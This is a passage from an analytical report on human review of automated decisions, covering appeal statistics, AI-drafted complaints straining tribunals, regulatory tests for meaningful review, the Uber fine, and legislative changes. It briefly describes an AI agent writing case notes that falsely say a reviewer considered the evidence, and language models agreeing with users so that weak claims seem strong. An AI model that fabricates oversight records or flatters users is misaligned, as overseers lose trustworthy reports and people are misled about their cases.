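The reviewer's incentives matter too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplaces where individuals buy insurance have no such automatic review. In 2025 the large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid and 43 percent in the marketplaces. (The 67 percent covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it is not comparable with the previous year's 80.7 percent.) The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers review their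 refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will check them. This explanation is plausible, though the three programmes differ in many other ways. If it is right, a second level of review improves the first even in cases that never reach the second.

A high success rate can also be unrelated to the merits. In 72 percent of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions, the platform did not supply the content and the centre found for the user by default. Including those decisions, users won 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when the centre could examine the content. According to Maynard's figures, platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes that such bodies decided in late 2025, and defaults probably account for much of that as well.

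A user who wins by default may still not get their account back. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent it the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them, and it sided with the user in 35 percent of those. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, which do not consistently tell it whether they have complied. The centre says frustrated users write to it every week, and some of them presumably have a favourable decision but still no account.

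For these reasons, the overturn rate among appeals is not the system's error rate. Suppose that every reversal in Medicare Advantage corrected a real mistake. Then 9.3 percent of refusals were wrong if all the unappealed ones were right, and 80.7 percent if the unappealed ones were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Records of appeals alone cannot narrow that range, and they leave out wrong approvals. Finding the error rate would require rechecking a random sample of uncontested decisions.

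### How many people opt out

Organisations publish much less about opt-outs than about appeals. One such opt-out lets travellers at American airport checkpoints decline a face scan and have an officer check their identity document by eye. Even a reliable count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because a traveller who accepts the scan may be happy with it, may have missed the sign saying they can decline, or may not want to hold up the queue.

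About 73 percent of dismissal applications to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, come through its online portal, and the rest come by other means, according to the Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). The Commission plans to withdraw its paper forms and bring the portal's share close to 99 percent, with exceptions for people who need accessibility adjustments. People decide these cases however they arrive, so applicants who avoid the portal are not opting out of machine decisions. But the plan shows that an institution short of money may close an older channel while a large minority still uses it.

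### When AI drafts the appeal

AI tools can remove several barriers to appealing at once by telling someone that a complaints body exists, explaining its procedure and writing the complaint. According to Dynamic Business, the Fair Work Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, tried this by telling ChatGPT that he had lost his job and giving it a few facts. In less than ten minutes he had an application ready to file, a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story", and an estimate that he could expect 15,000 to 40,000 Australian dollars.

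The Commission received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, which had set a record. In *President's statement*, Hatcher (2026) expected the Commission's total workload to have grown by more than 70 percent in three years and inferred that AI was the main cause. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but that link broke down at about the time AI tools became popular, and AI-written language is now widespread in applications.

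The inference is reasonable, but timing alone cannot show how much of the growth AI caused. The General Manager's statement lists other pressures on the Commission, including a programme of major cases and a court ruling that left it with about 1,400 more questions of jurisdiction to decide. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of applicants surveyed in research for the Commission said they had used AI. Some of them would have applied without it.

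Other complaints bodies report similar growth. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54 percent in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office attributes part of the increase to AI tools that direct people looking for help to it, which supports the view that many people had not known where to complain. Its inquiries rose by only 19 percent, so a smaller share of complaints now seems to lead to an inquiry. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the country's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent on a year earlier. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies in Britain and found a broad rise over three years, but he calls the evidence that AI caused it circumstantial and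 anecdotal.

Health insurers may be the next to face many more appeals. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, a company whose language model writes patients' appeal letters and sends them to the insurer. People appeal 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage refusals, or about 470,000 a year. If such tools raised that share to 50 percent, insurers would have to reconsider about 2 million refusals a year.

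### Whether AI-drafted complaints succeed

Two large American studies point in opposite directions. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints that consumers made about financial companies between 2015 and 2024 through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that forwards complaints to the companies for a response. Shin and colleagues estimated that using a language model raised a consumer's chance of getting relief by 6.9 percentage points. Their method was designed to separate the tool's effect from differences between people who use it and people who don't. They found signs of one such difference, that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use AI.

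In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterwards, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the study. Their average number of filings per quarter rose by 55 percent, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly.

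Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, so he looked for three signs of it in the text of 12,842 complaints: sentences of similar length, words that AI models use often, and an unusually varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so he subtracted their share and estimated that 13.9 percent of recent complaints written without a court form showed clear signs of AI drafting. The estimate probably excludes people who used AI only for research or light editing.

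The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints. Yet of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs in the flagged cases won no more often than other plaintiffs. Many recent cases are still open, so the gap could change as they finish.

One explanation is that AI improves the presentation of a complaint without improving the case behind it. A federal complaint must state specific facts that make a legal claim plausible, and a long list of citations does not supply them. AI may also lead people to file cases they would once have dropped. Language models tend to agree with their users, so someone with a weak claim may come to believe it is strong.

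The difference between the two studies may also come from who decides. A bank can settle a well-written complaint because paying is cheaper than arguing, whereas a judge has to dismiss a claim with no legal basis. If so, AI drafting will help most in appeals to a company's own staff. A higher success rate there would not necessarily mean reviewers were correcting more mistakes.

The share of plaintiffs without lawyers in federal courts rose most in civil rights cases and a broad category of cases under other statutes. It fell in Social Security cases, which often concern refused benefits, so the growth in federal cases does not show that AI has led more people to sue over benefit decisions.

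### How the reviewing bodies have responded

The Fair Work Commission has to cut its budget by about 11 percent, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026), so it is trying to settle cases earlier rather than hire more staff. In a pilot, experienced staff contact both sides, usually within 14 days and often before the employer has filed a response, and hold a conference only when they need one. Early results suggest many cases can end quickly this way.

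The Commission has also introduced rules on AI use, which took effect on 20 October 2026. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a document must disclose it, and a person, not another AI tool, must check that the facts and legal references are correct. These rules may reduce citations of invented court cases, but they apply only after someone has decided to file. Hall & Wilcox note that, according to the Commission's research, AI has its greatest influence before filing, when it encourages people to bring a claim.

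As part of its response, the Commission is also considering an AI voice agent that would answer its helpline and redirect callers who need a different body. This could shorten the wait for people who need staff, but callers looking for a human would reach a machine first. The Commission is also developing an AI tool that alerts specialist staff to possible problems in applications to approve workplace agreements, while Commission members continue to make the decisions.

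Platforms can restrict people who complain. In the second half of 2025, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, by Maynard's count, while deciding 7 million complaints. Suspensions protect reviewers from large numbers of junk complaints, but YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, and it reverses fewer of its decisions than most other large platforms.

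### Wider access or exhausted reviewers

There is good evidence that AI helps people who would otherwise not complain. In the federal courts, 79.4 percent of complaints flagged as AI-drafted came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2 percent of the others, so habitual litigants do not explain these cases. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* says that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and a clearer complaint also helps the agency that receives it. Cohen-Sasson adds that more people can win even if the success rate stays the same, and that being heard has some value even for those who lose.

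However, he found no sign that the growth came mainly from poorer litigants. Among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release.

There is also evidence of strain. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) describes a New Zealand tenant who used AI to claim 40,000 New Zealand dollars over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer. The tribunal awarded 80 dollars, and staff had to read the whole claim to find the part that justified the award. If enough people file claims like this, those with urgent and well-founded cases will wait longer.

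Which effect is larger depends on how many of the additional appeals have merit. An institution can get some idea of this from its overturn rate as volumes rise. If the rate holds steady, as it did in Medicare Advantage while appeals became more common, the new appeals are probably about as strong as the earlier ones. If it falls towards the reviewers' break-even point, the extra reviews will soon stop being worthwhile. Healthcare Dive reports that in New York, appeals against insurers and reversals both rose over the period of a study of about 51,000 cases, though AI may have had nothing to do with this.

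The burden of review depends on the length of appeals as well as their number, and AI makes them longer. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service found that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints appeared to be largely AI-written. Lipson reports in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* that some people answered the service's six-page provisional decisions with more than 200 pages. The service doesn't yet regard this as a major operational problem. But if a third of complaints took twice as long to read, total reading time would grow by a third even if the number of complaints stayed the same.

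## How courts and regulators tell real review from token review

An institution that receives more appeals than it can read may keep up by having its reviewers sign whatever the machine drafts. This should give it no legal advantage, because a decision with only token review still counts as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. But someone has to show that the review was token, and most of the evidence is in the institution's own records.

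### What a reviewer needs

The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic test in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) highlights the practical advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

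The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a more detailed draft on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) lists five things a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
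- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. An organisation cannot count the people who designed the system or entered the data as reviewers. The review must also happen before the decision takes effect.

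The draft sets stricter requirements for how many decisions a person reviews than for how deeply they review each one. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the employee had agreed a later start with her supervisor, the clocking-in data would not show it. The benefits reviewer whose screen showed only "no document received" could also meet this standard, because she considered the data behind the decision, even though the agent had written that data.

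The draft uses a separate term for appeals, "human intervention", which means review after a solely automated decision. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should have the original facts and consider any new evidence from the person affected, so here the reviewer would have to look at the claimant's photograph. The organisation should also monitor the results, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. It has one month to respond, and can take two more if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. A claimant whose AI agent contests every letter might therefore wait three months.

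The draft is not yet final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. That guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the finished code into account, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance.

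### Time and motive

The ICO's five criteria do not mention time, although a reviewer without enough of it cannot make much use of the things they list. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the time allowed match the judgment involved. Confirming that a picture shows someone driving is quick, but deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. Likewise, a benefits reviewer can see in seconds whether a document arrived, but needs longer to judge whether the claimant had a good reason for sending it late.

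The EDPS also takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Three resemble the ICO's: a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the decision, and the freedom to override it. The fourth is "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to protect the people affected.

In two of its examples, staff had the formal power to correct an automated system, so a regulator who read only their job descriptions might have concluded that the review was real. From 2014 to 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. But they had heavy workloads and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt system generated debt notices by comparing welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. Staff were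 supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This would be a sensible rule for high-volume work, but the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so nobody can be fined for ignoring the proposal.

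The EDPS and the ICO also define "meaningful" differently. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, whereas the ICO asks whether the reviewer had real influence. A conscientious reviewer can meet the ICO's test without meeting the EDPS's. The reviewer in the cost model, for example, did more harm than good whenever fewer than 7.7 percent of the decisions were wrong. The ICO's test seems better for a legal right, because a claimant is entitled to someone who can change her result even if review does not improve results on average. The EDPS's test is more useful to an office deciding whether to have a person review every decision.

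### When a recommendation is already the decision

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision if others draw strongly on it. Article 22 could therefore apply to the credit agency even if the bank's employee had full authority and excellent training.

This is the only one of these tests that binds courts across the EU. It also lets a regulator measure how often the people who are supposed to decide depart from the machine's recommendation. However, the court set no threshold, and a low rate is hard to interpret. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. This could be because they deferred to it too readily or because it was right about that often.

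Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly. A perfect reviewer would agree with 98 percent of the refusals, and a reviewer who catches a third of the errors would agree with 99.3 percent. One who upholds every refusal without opening the file would agree with 100 percent. These rates are almost the same, though the first reviewer helps 20 more people than the last. Planting known errors among the cases and counting how many each reviewer catches would distinguish the reviewers far more clearly.

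The rate at which reviewers overrule the machine should also be calculated separately for refusals. Suppose the machine recommends 240 approvals and 60 refusals, and the reviewer changes 12 of the approvals to refusals but none of the refusals to approvals. She has disagreed with the machine in 4 percent of cases, which may look like independence, but its recommendation was final for everyone it refused. The German finding that the Court of Justice relied on was also about refusals.

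### Who has to prove that the review was real

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed token review in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against Uber. The company had deactivated four drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had been involved in the decisions. In three of the four cases, the court found that Uber had failed to show that this involvement was meaningful. Among other things, Uber had not said what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

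The court expected the company to show that its review was real, which put the burden of proof on the side that has the records. A driver cannot know whether an employee in another country spent half an hour on his trip records or clicked a button, so he would have almost no chance of proving that a review was token. The Ola ruling dealt mainly with drivers' access to information. The court ordered Ola to explain processing such as its fraud-probability scores, and drivers need that kind of explanation to know what they can contest.

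Under the UK draft, organisations should likewise keep a record of how a person took part in each decision. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The draft uses "must" for the ban on token gestures and the rule about timing, but "should" for the five criteria and the record. An organisation without records would probably still struggle to defend itself, as Uber did in Amsterdam.

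Agents make it easier to produce false records of human review, even by accident. If an agent drafts the case note as well as the decision, it may write that the reviewer "considered all the evidence" before the reviewer has opened anything. A log of which documents the reviewer opened, for how long, and what they changed would be better evidence, provided that the agent cannot write to the log.

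### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The failure was simpler here, because the authority found that nobody had reviewed Uber's decisions to block drivers between 2018 and 2022. The fine also covers telling drivers too little, and the authority has not said how much is for each violation. Uber has since stopped the conduct, according to the European Data Protection Board, and its appeal is pending.

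The authority based the amount on Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of that, a little under half the legal maximum of 4 percent. The fine is the second-largest ever issued under the GDPR.

The public doesn't know how many drivers the case concerns, because the authority has published no total. Uber told Sterling that, by its own count, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the other four years and every suspension for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported in August that neither side had published the full decision.

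The $966 million fine almost certainly exceeds what Uber saved by skipping review. If each review took half an hour of a Californian state employee's time, which costs $47, the fine would pay for about 20 million reviews, or 4 million for each year of the conduct. Uber's savings could have approached the fine only if it had blocked drivers on an enormous scale.

A company deciding whether to hire reviewers will also consider the chance of being caught. If it put that chance at 5 percent, the expected fine would be about $48 million, enough to pay for a million reviews. That still gives Uber a strong reason to review suspensions, but it gives a much weaker one to an institution with tens of millions of decisions to review, unless the fine grows with the number of people affected.

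Delay weakens the incentive further. According to CNIL, the French regulator, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to it on the drivers' behalf in 2020, and the fine came six years later. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million for other breaches, so the authorities had not ignored it. But the managers who saved the money may have left long before the company pays, and the fine does not compensate the drivers. Sterling reported that a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

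The case also involved fairly simple software. A rating fell too low or a fraud flag appeared, and the account closed. The authority did not have to work out which of an agent's forty steps had determined the outcome, or whether a tired employee had really read the file. To avoid a fine like Uber's as cheaply as possible, a company might have an employee spend 90 seconds on each case, at a cost of about $2.35 per case. The Amsterdam rulings suggest that this would not be an adequate defence, but they concerned a handful of drivers, and the case that led to the fine did not address this kind of brief review.

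### Humans in name only

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word for adding people to a system mainly to make it look safe. The paper compares this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are, and criticizes the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase makes sense in control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can monitor or redirect the process. A system that decides loan applications has no such loop, since its answer goes to the applicant. In everyday speech, someone who is kept "in the loop" receives information and usually does nothing with it. A supplier can use the phrase for a system that only keeps people informed, and customers may assume that a person can monitor or redirect it.

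Wilson and colleagues think the law rewards claims of human involvement, because the GDPR's protections for automated decisions no longer apply once a human takes part. They propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If there is no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely.

The argument is mainly about language, and the paper does not measure how common the practice is. However, the ICO has found a similar practice in recruitment. Most of the employers it questioned believed that their automated tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. In its case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances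 at the red ones before clicking to reject them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

Such employers may be sincere. The manager makes real decisions about the green candidates, and she probably sees the whole process as her own work. But the applicants who are rejected before reaching her get no human review, and they have the most reason to want it.

This makes official figures on automation hard to trust. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft guidance's likely impact, reports that only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they made automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that true automation is rare because people remain involved. Its own findings on recruitment suggest another explanation, that some of those people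 are rubber-stamping. The same assessment cites a survey of businesses using AI in which 84 percent said they check its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking, but the employers in the recruitment inquiry might well have given similar answers.

One weakness of the test Wilson and colleagues propose is that even a careful reviewer will have little visible effect if the machine is very accurate. An institution could answer the charge of humanwashing by publishing how many planted errors its reviewers catch. If it has never measured this, it has little basis for advertising its human oversight as a safeguard.

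### A reviewer who clears 300 agent decisions a day

Suppose a benefits office has an AI agent prepare every decision and requires a caseworker to approve each one before it takes effect. A caseworker who clears 300 decisions in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each.

| What the tests require | What this caseworker has |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes on paper, but less in practice if her targets reward speed |
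| Competence | Probably in benefits law, but less so in how the agent fails |
| Relevant information | Only the agent's summary, unless she opens the file |
| Enough time | Enough to check a name and a date, but not to read the documents |
| Involvement before the decision takes effect | Yes for the final step, but not for letters and deadlines the agent has already sent |
| Involvement in every decision | A click in every case, but thought in only some |

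A reviewer with 300 cases might use her time better by spending 15 minutes on each of 20 difficult ones, which would leave 32 seconds for each of the other 280. Most managers would recommend this, and she would probably catch more errors than if she divided her time evenly. Under the UK draft, however, she would be meaningfully involved in only 20 decisions, and the decisions on the other 280 claimants would be solely automated.

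The agent's earlier steps may also count as decisions. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, has not made a decision. If the office fixed the deadline at ten days for everyone, the agent only applied the rule. If the agent chose ten days for this claimant after analysing her file, that choice looks like a decision, and so does its judgment that her photograph was unreadable. It is less clear whether either would be *significant* enough to count, because the harm came only when the payment stopped. If a missed deadline almost always leads to a refusal, a regulator could follow the reasoning in SCHUFA, treat the agent's earlier choice as the real decision and ask whether anyone reviewed that choice.

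The caseworker would then need to see the important choices along the way before they affected anyone, or at least be able to reverse them. The ICO recommends systems whose audit trail shows the key decision points, which would let her start with the unreadable photograph instead of the missed deadline. But an agent that takes forty steps may still leave a longer trail than she can read in 90 seconds, and if another AI condenses it, she is back to relying on a summary.

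Regulators have not yet settled how their tests apply to such work. The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, which ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026, included automated decisions among its six themes, but Rijo points out that the document is not binding. For now, an office could test its own arrangements by giving a second caseworker half an hour to review each of a sample of refusals that the first approved in 90 seconds. If the second caseworker finds many more errors, the office has good evidence that the first review was token. A claimant's lawyer could use that evidence against the office, which may be why few offices would volunteer to run the test.

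The office could instead admit that the agent decides alone and give proper review to everyone who asks for it. Spending 90 seconds approving each of the 10 million decisions in the cost model would take about 156 caseworkers. Half-hour reviews for the 1 percent who ask would take 31, and those reviewers would have time to read the evidence. In the UK, the ICO presents this as a legitimate choice for most decisions, as long as the office informs people and lets them contest the result. In the EU, the office would first need one of Article 22's exceptions, most likely a national law allowing the agent to decide. Without one, its lawful option is to have people properly consider all 10 million cases, which at half an hour each would take 3,125 caseworkers. Having 156 people click "approve" would take about a twentieth of that staff, and claimants would find it hard to detect from outside.

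## How lawmakers have weighed the right against its cost

An office that cannot afford 3,125 caseworkers can instead ask the legislature to make the obligation cheaper to meet. Since 2018, lawmakers or governments in Brazil, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all reconsidered a promise of human review, usually after complaints that it was too burdensome. Their choices show how much political support the promise has when it competes with growth or cheap credit. They are weak evidence of how many people actually reach a human, because the right can remain law while reviewers spend 90 seconds on each case.

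### Brazil takes the person out of the review

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of August 2018 let people ask for "a natural person" to review decisions that a machine alone had made about them, including decisions on credit and employment. In December 2018, days before leaving office, President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure that deleted the reference to a natural person but kept the right to a review.

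In 2019, Brazil's Congress tried to restore a softer version of the human review requirement. It told the new data protection authority to set the details, taking account of an organisation's nature and size and the volume of data it processed. The authority could therefore have given start-ups lighter duties. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that July, and Congress did not override him.

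The veto message argued that opening every automated decision to human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It also predicted that this would harm credit-risk analysis, and in turn the supply and price of credit, inflation and even monetary policy.

This is a very large effect to expect from an appeals desk. The cost of review depends mainly on how many people request it, which the message did not estimate. At a request rate of 1 percent, 31 reviewers would be needed under the cost model, and paying them would hardly change the price of credit. At 20 percent the worry would be more reasonable, but the vetoed paragraph already allowed the authority to adjust the duty to the volume of requests.

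Brazilians can still request a review and ask for the criteria behind a decision, subject to trade secrets, but a company may use software to do the review. In 2019 that often meant running the same model on the same file and getting the same answer. A current AI agent could read the person's letter and correct the record, so the right is probably worth more now than when Bolsonaro signed the veto. It still doesn't give people a human reviewer who can depart from the rule or answer for the result.

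The Senate returned to the subject in December 2024, when it passed an artificial intelligence bill and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. For high-risk systems, the Senate's text includes a right to human review that takes account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. This would restore human review, but a company could use the qualification to argue that review is no longer sensible once its system is good enough.

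### The United States drops an opt-out and keeps the appeal

The White House Blueprint of 2022 was not binding, but in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, made part of it mandatory for those agencies. Its memorandum M-24-10 covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights. By December 2024, agencies using such AI had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, and give timely human consideration to anyone who wanted to contest a result.

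The memorandum also allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or that offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency. The first ground reflects much of Huq's argument about accuracy, and the second is an explicit exception for cost.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 to help remove barriers to the government's use of AI. The new version dropped the general opt-out, which had been in effect for about four months. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must still train operators, keep humans accountable, and give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". A benefit claimant may therefore still get a human review after a refusal, but she is no longer generally promised a person before the decision. Both memoranda are instructions to agencies,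 so neither gave her a right she could enforce in court.

California's rules make a similar trade-off but leave the choice to the business. The state's privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. A business that uses software to make significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs or health care, must normally let people opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers what the person submits and has the authority to change the decision.

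Most businesses will probably offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, because only people with a bad result have much reason to appeal. Anyone can opt out for any reason, and the business then has to make that person's decision from scratch another way. Offering an appeal instead is also defensible because appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong than average. However, it doesn't help someone who objects to automated decisions altogether, since she has to accept one before she can reach a human.

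The regulator narrowed the rules before adopting them. An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision, but the final version covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can therefore avoid the rules by adding a person who understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. This is the same boundary as in Article 22 of the GDPR, and it similarly tempts businesses to add someone who meets the criteria only nominally.

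Colorado's 2024 AI law provided for an appeal against adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing, with human review "if technically feasible". Read literally, that exception is narrow, because it is nearly always technically possible to hand a file to a person, and the expense of paying a reviewer would not qualify. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. Its replacement, SB 26-189 of 2026, changes much of the law but still provides for "meaningful human review".

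Federal action also threatens state rules like these. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law by name for its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, not for its human review. But if a court struck down a whole law over one of its duties, the appeal could be lost too. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

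### The United Kingdom moves from prohibition to safeguards

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, unless the decision involves sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The government said the change would let organisations adopt useful technology with more confidence.

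The safeguards are close to those that Article 22 already attached to its exceptions. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. But it no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify leaving the human out, and can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

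A British benefits office no longer needs Parliament to specifically authorise its agent, and it can reserve its reviewers for people who ask for a review. This harms people who were wrongly refused but don't ask, because they didn't understand the notice or gave up. Under a prohibition, a regulator could act for them over the missing reviewer without waiting for a complaint. Under the new rules, it can still punish an office that gives no notice or ignores appeals, but the automated refusal is lawful.

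Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, which makes the ICO's guidance less important. A future government could use this power to close loopholes as token review takes new forms. It could also declare that a brief click is enough, which would remove the safeguards from many decisions.

### The European argument over "necessary"

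On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It presented the package as simplification and estimated that it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Commission made the proposal without an impact assessment, so it had not examined what people would lose from the changes.

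The Commission wanted two changes to Article 22, described in *Beyond Simplification* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposed both. The first would have reworded the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement of when such decisions are allowed. EDRi calls this a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. The two versions could allow the same decisions on paper but differ in doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly and have less reason to read a list of permitted uses that way.

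The second change mattered more. Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract. The Commission would have let a company meet this test even if a human could have made the same decision.

There is a reasonable argument for the Commission's position. People decided on loans for centuries without computers, so if automation counted as unnecessary whenever a human could make the decision, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. Data protection authorities had already taken a middle position in their 2018 guidelines. They read "necessary" strictly, but accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to make the first selection, because people could not practically read them all.

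The guidelines therefore already allow an exception to the right when the volume of decisions is high. The Commission's wording would have allowed one at any volume. A lender with 40 applications a day, which two employees could easily handle, could have automated every refusal and called this necessary because it has to decide on an application before it can lend. The Commission did ask companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but this test doesn't compare automation with decisions made by people.

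The Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not accept this unchanged. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a first compromise that had removed the change to Article 22 (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The next version brought part of the change back. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". That text puts the point about contracts in recital 38, in the explanatory preamble. The revised text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps this arrangement, and its recital 38 explains that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make the decision.

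Supporters of the Commission's version saw this as a defeat. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law professor who had argued for the reform with the International Center for Law & Economics, complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the most useful clarification "did not survive in operative text" and that the compromise leaves data protection authorities to decide how far automation may go. He is right that a recital is not binding by itself. But the authorities' role is less new than he suggests, since the GDPR has always made their joint board responsible for guidelines on when Article 22's exceptions apply.

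He may also underrate the legal effect of a recital. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice used the GDPR's preamble to give people safeguards that the article did not mention. A bank that had automated its refusals could use the same method in its own favour by citing recital 38, and a court might well accept that the legislature had told it how to read "necessary". The compromise keeps the prohibition but may have made its largest exception easier to use.

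### The Council's mandate and Parliament's turn

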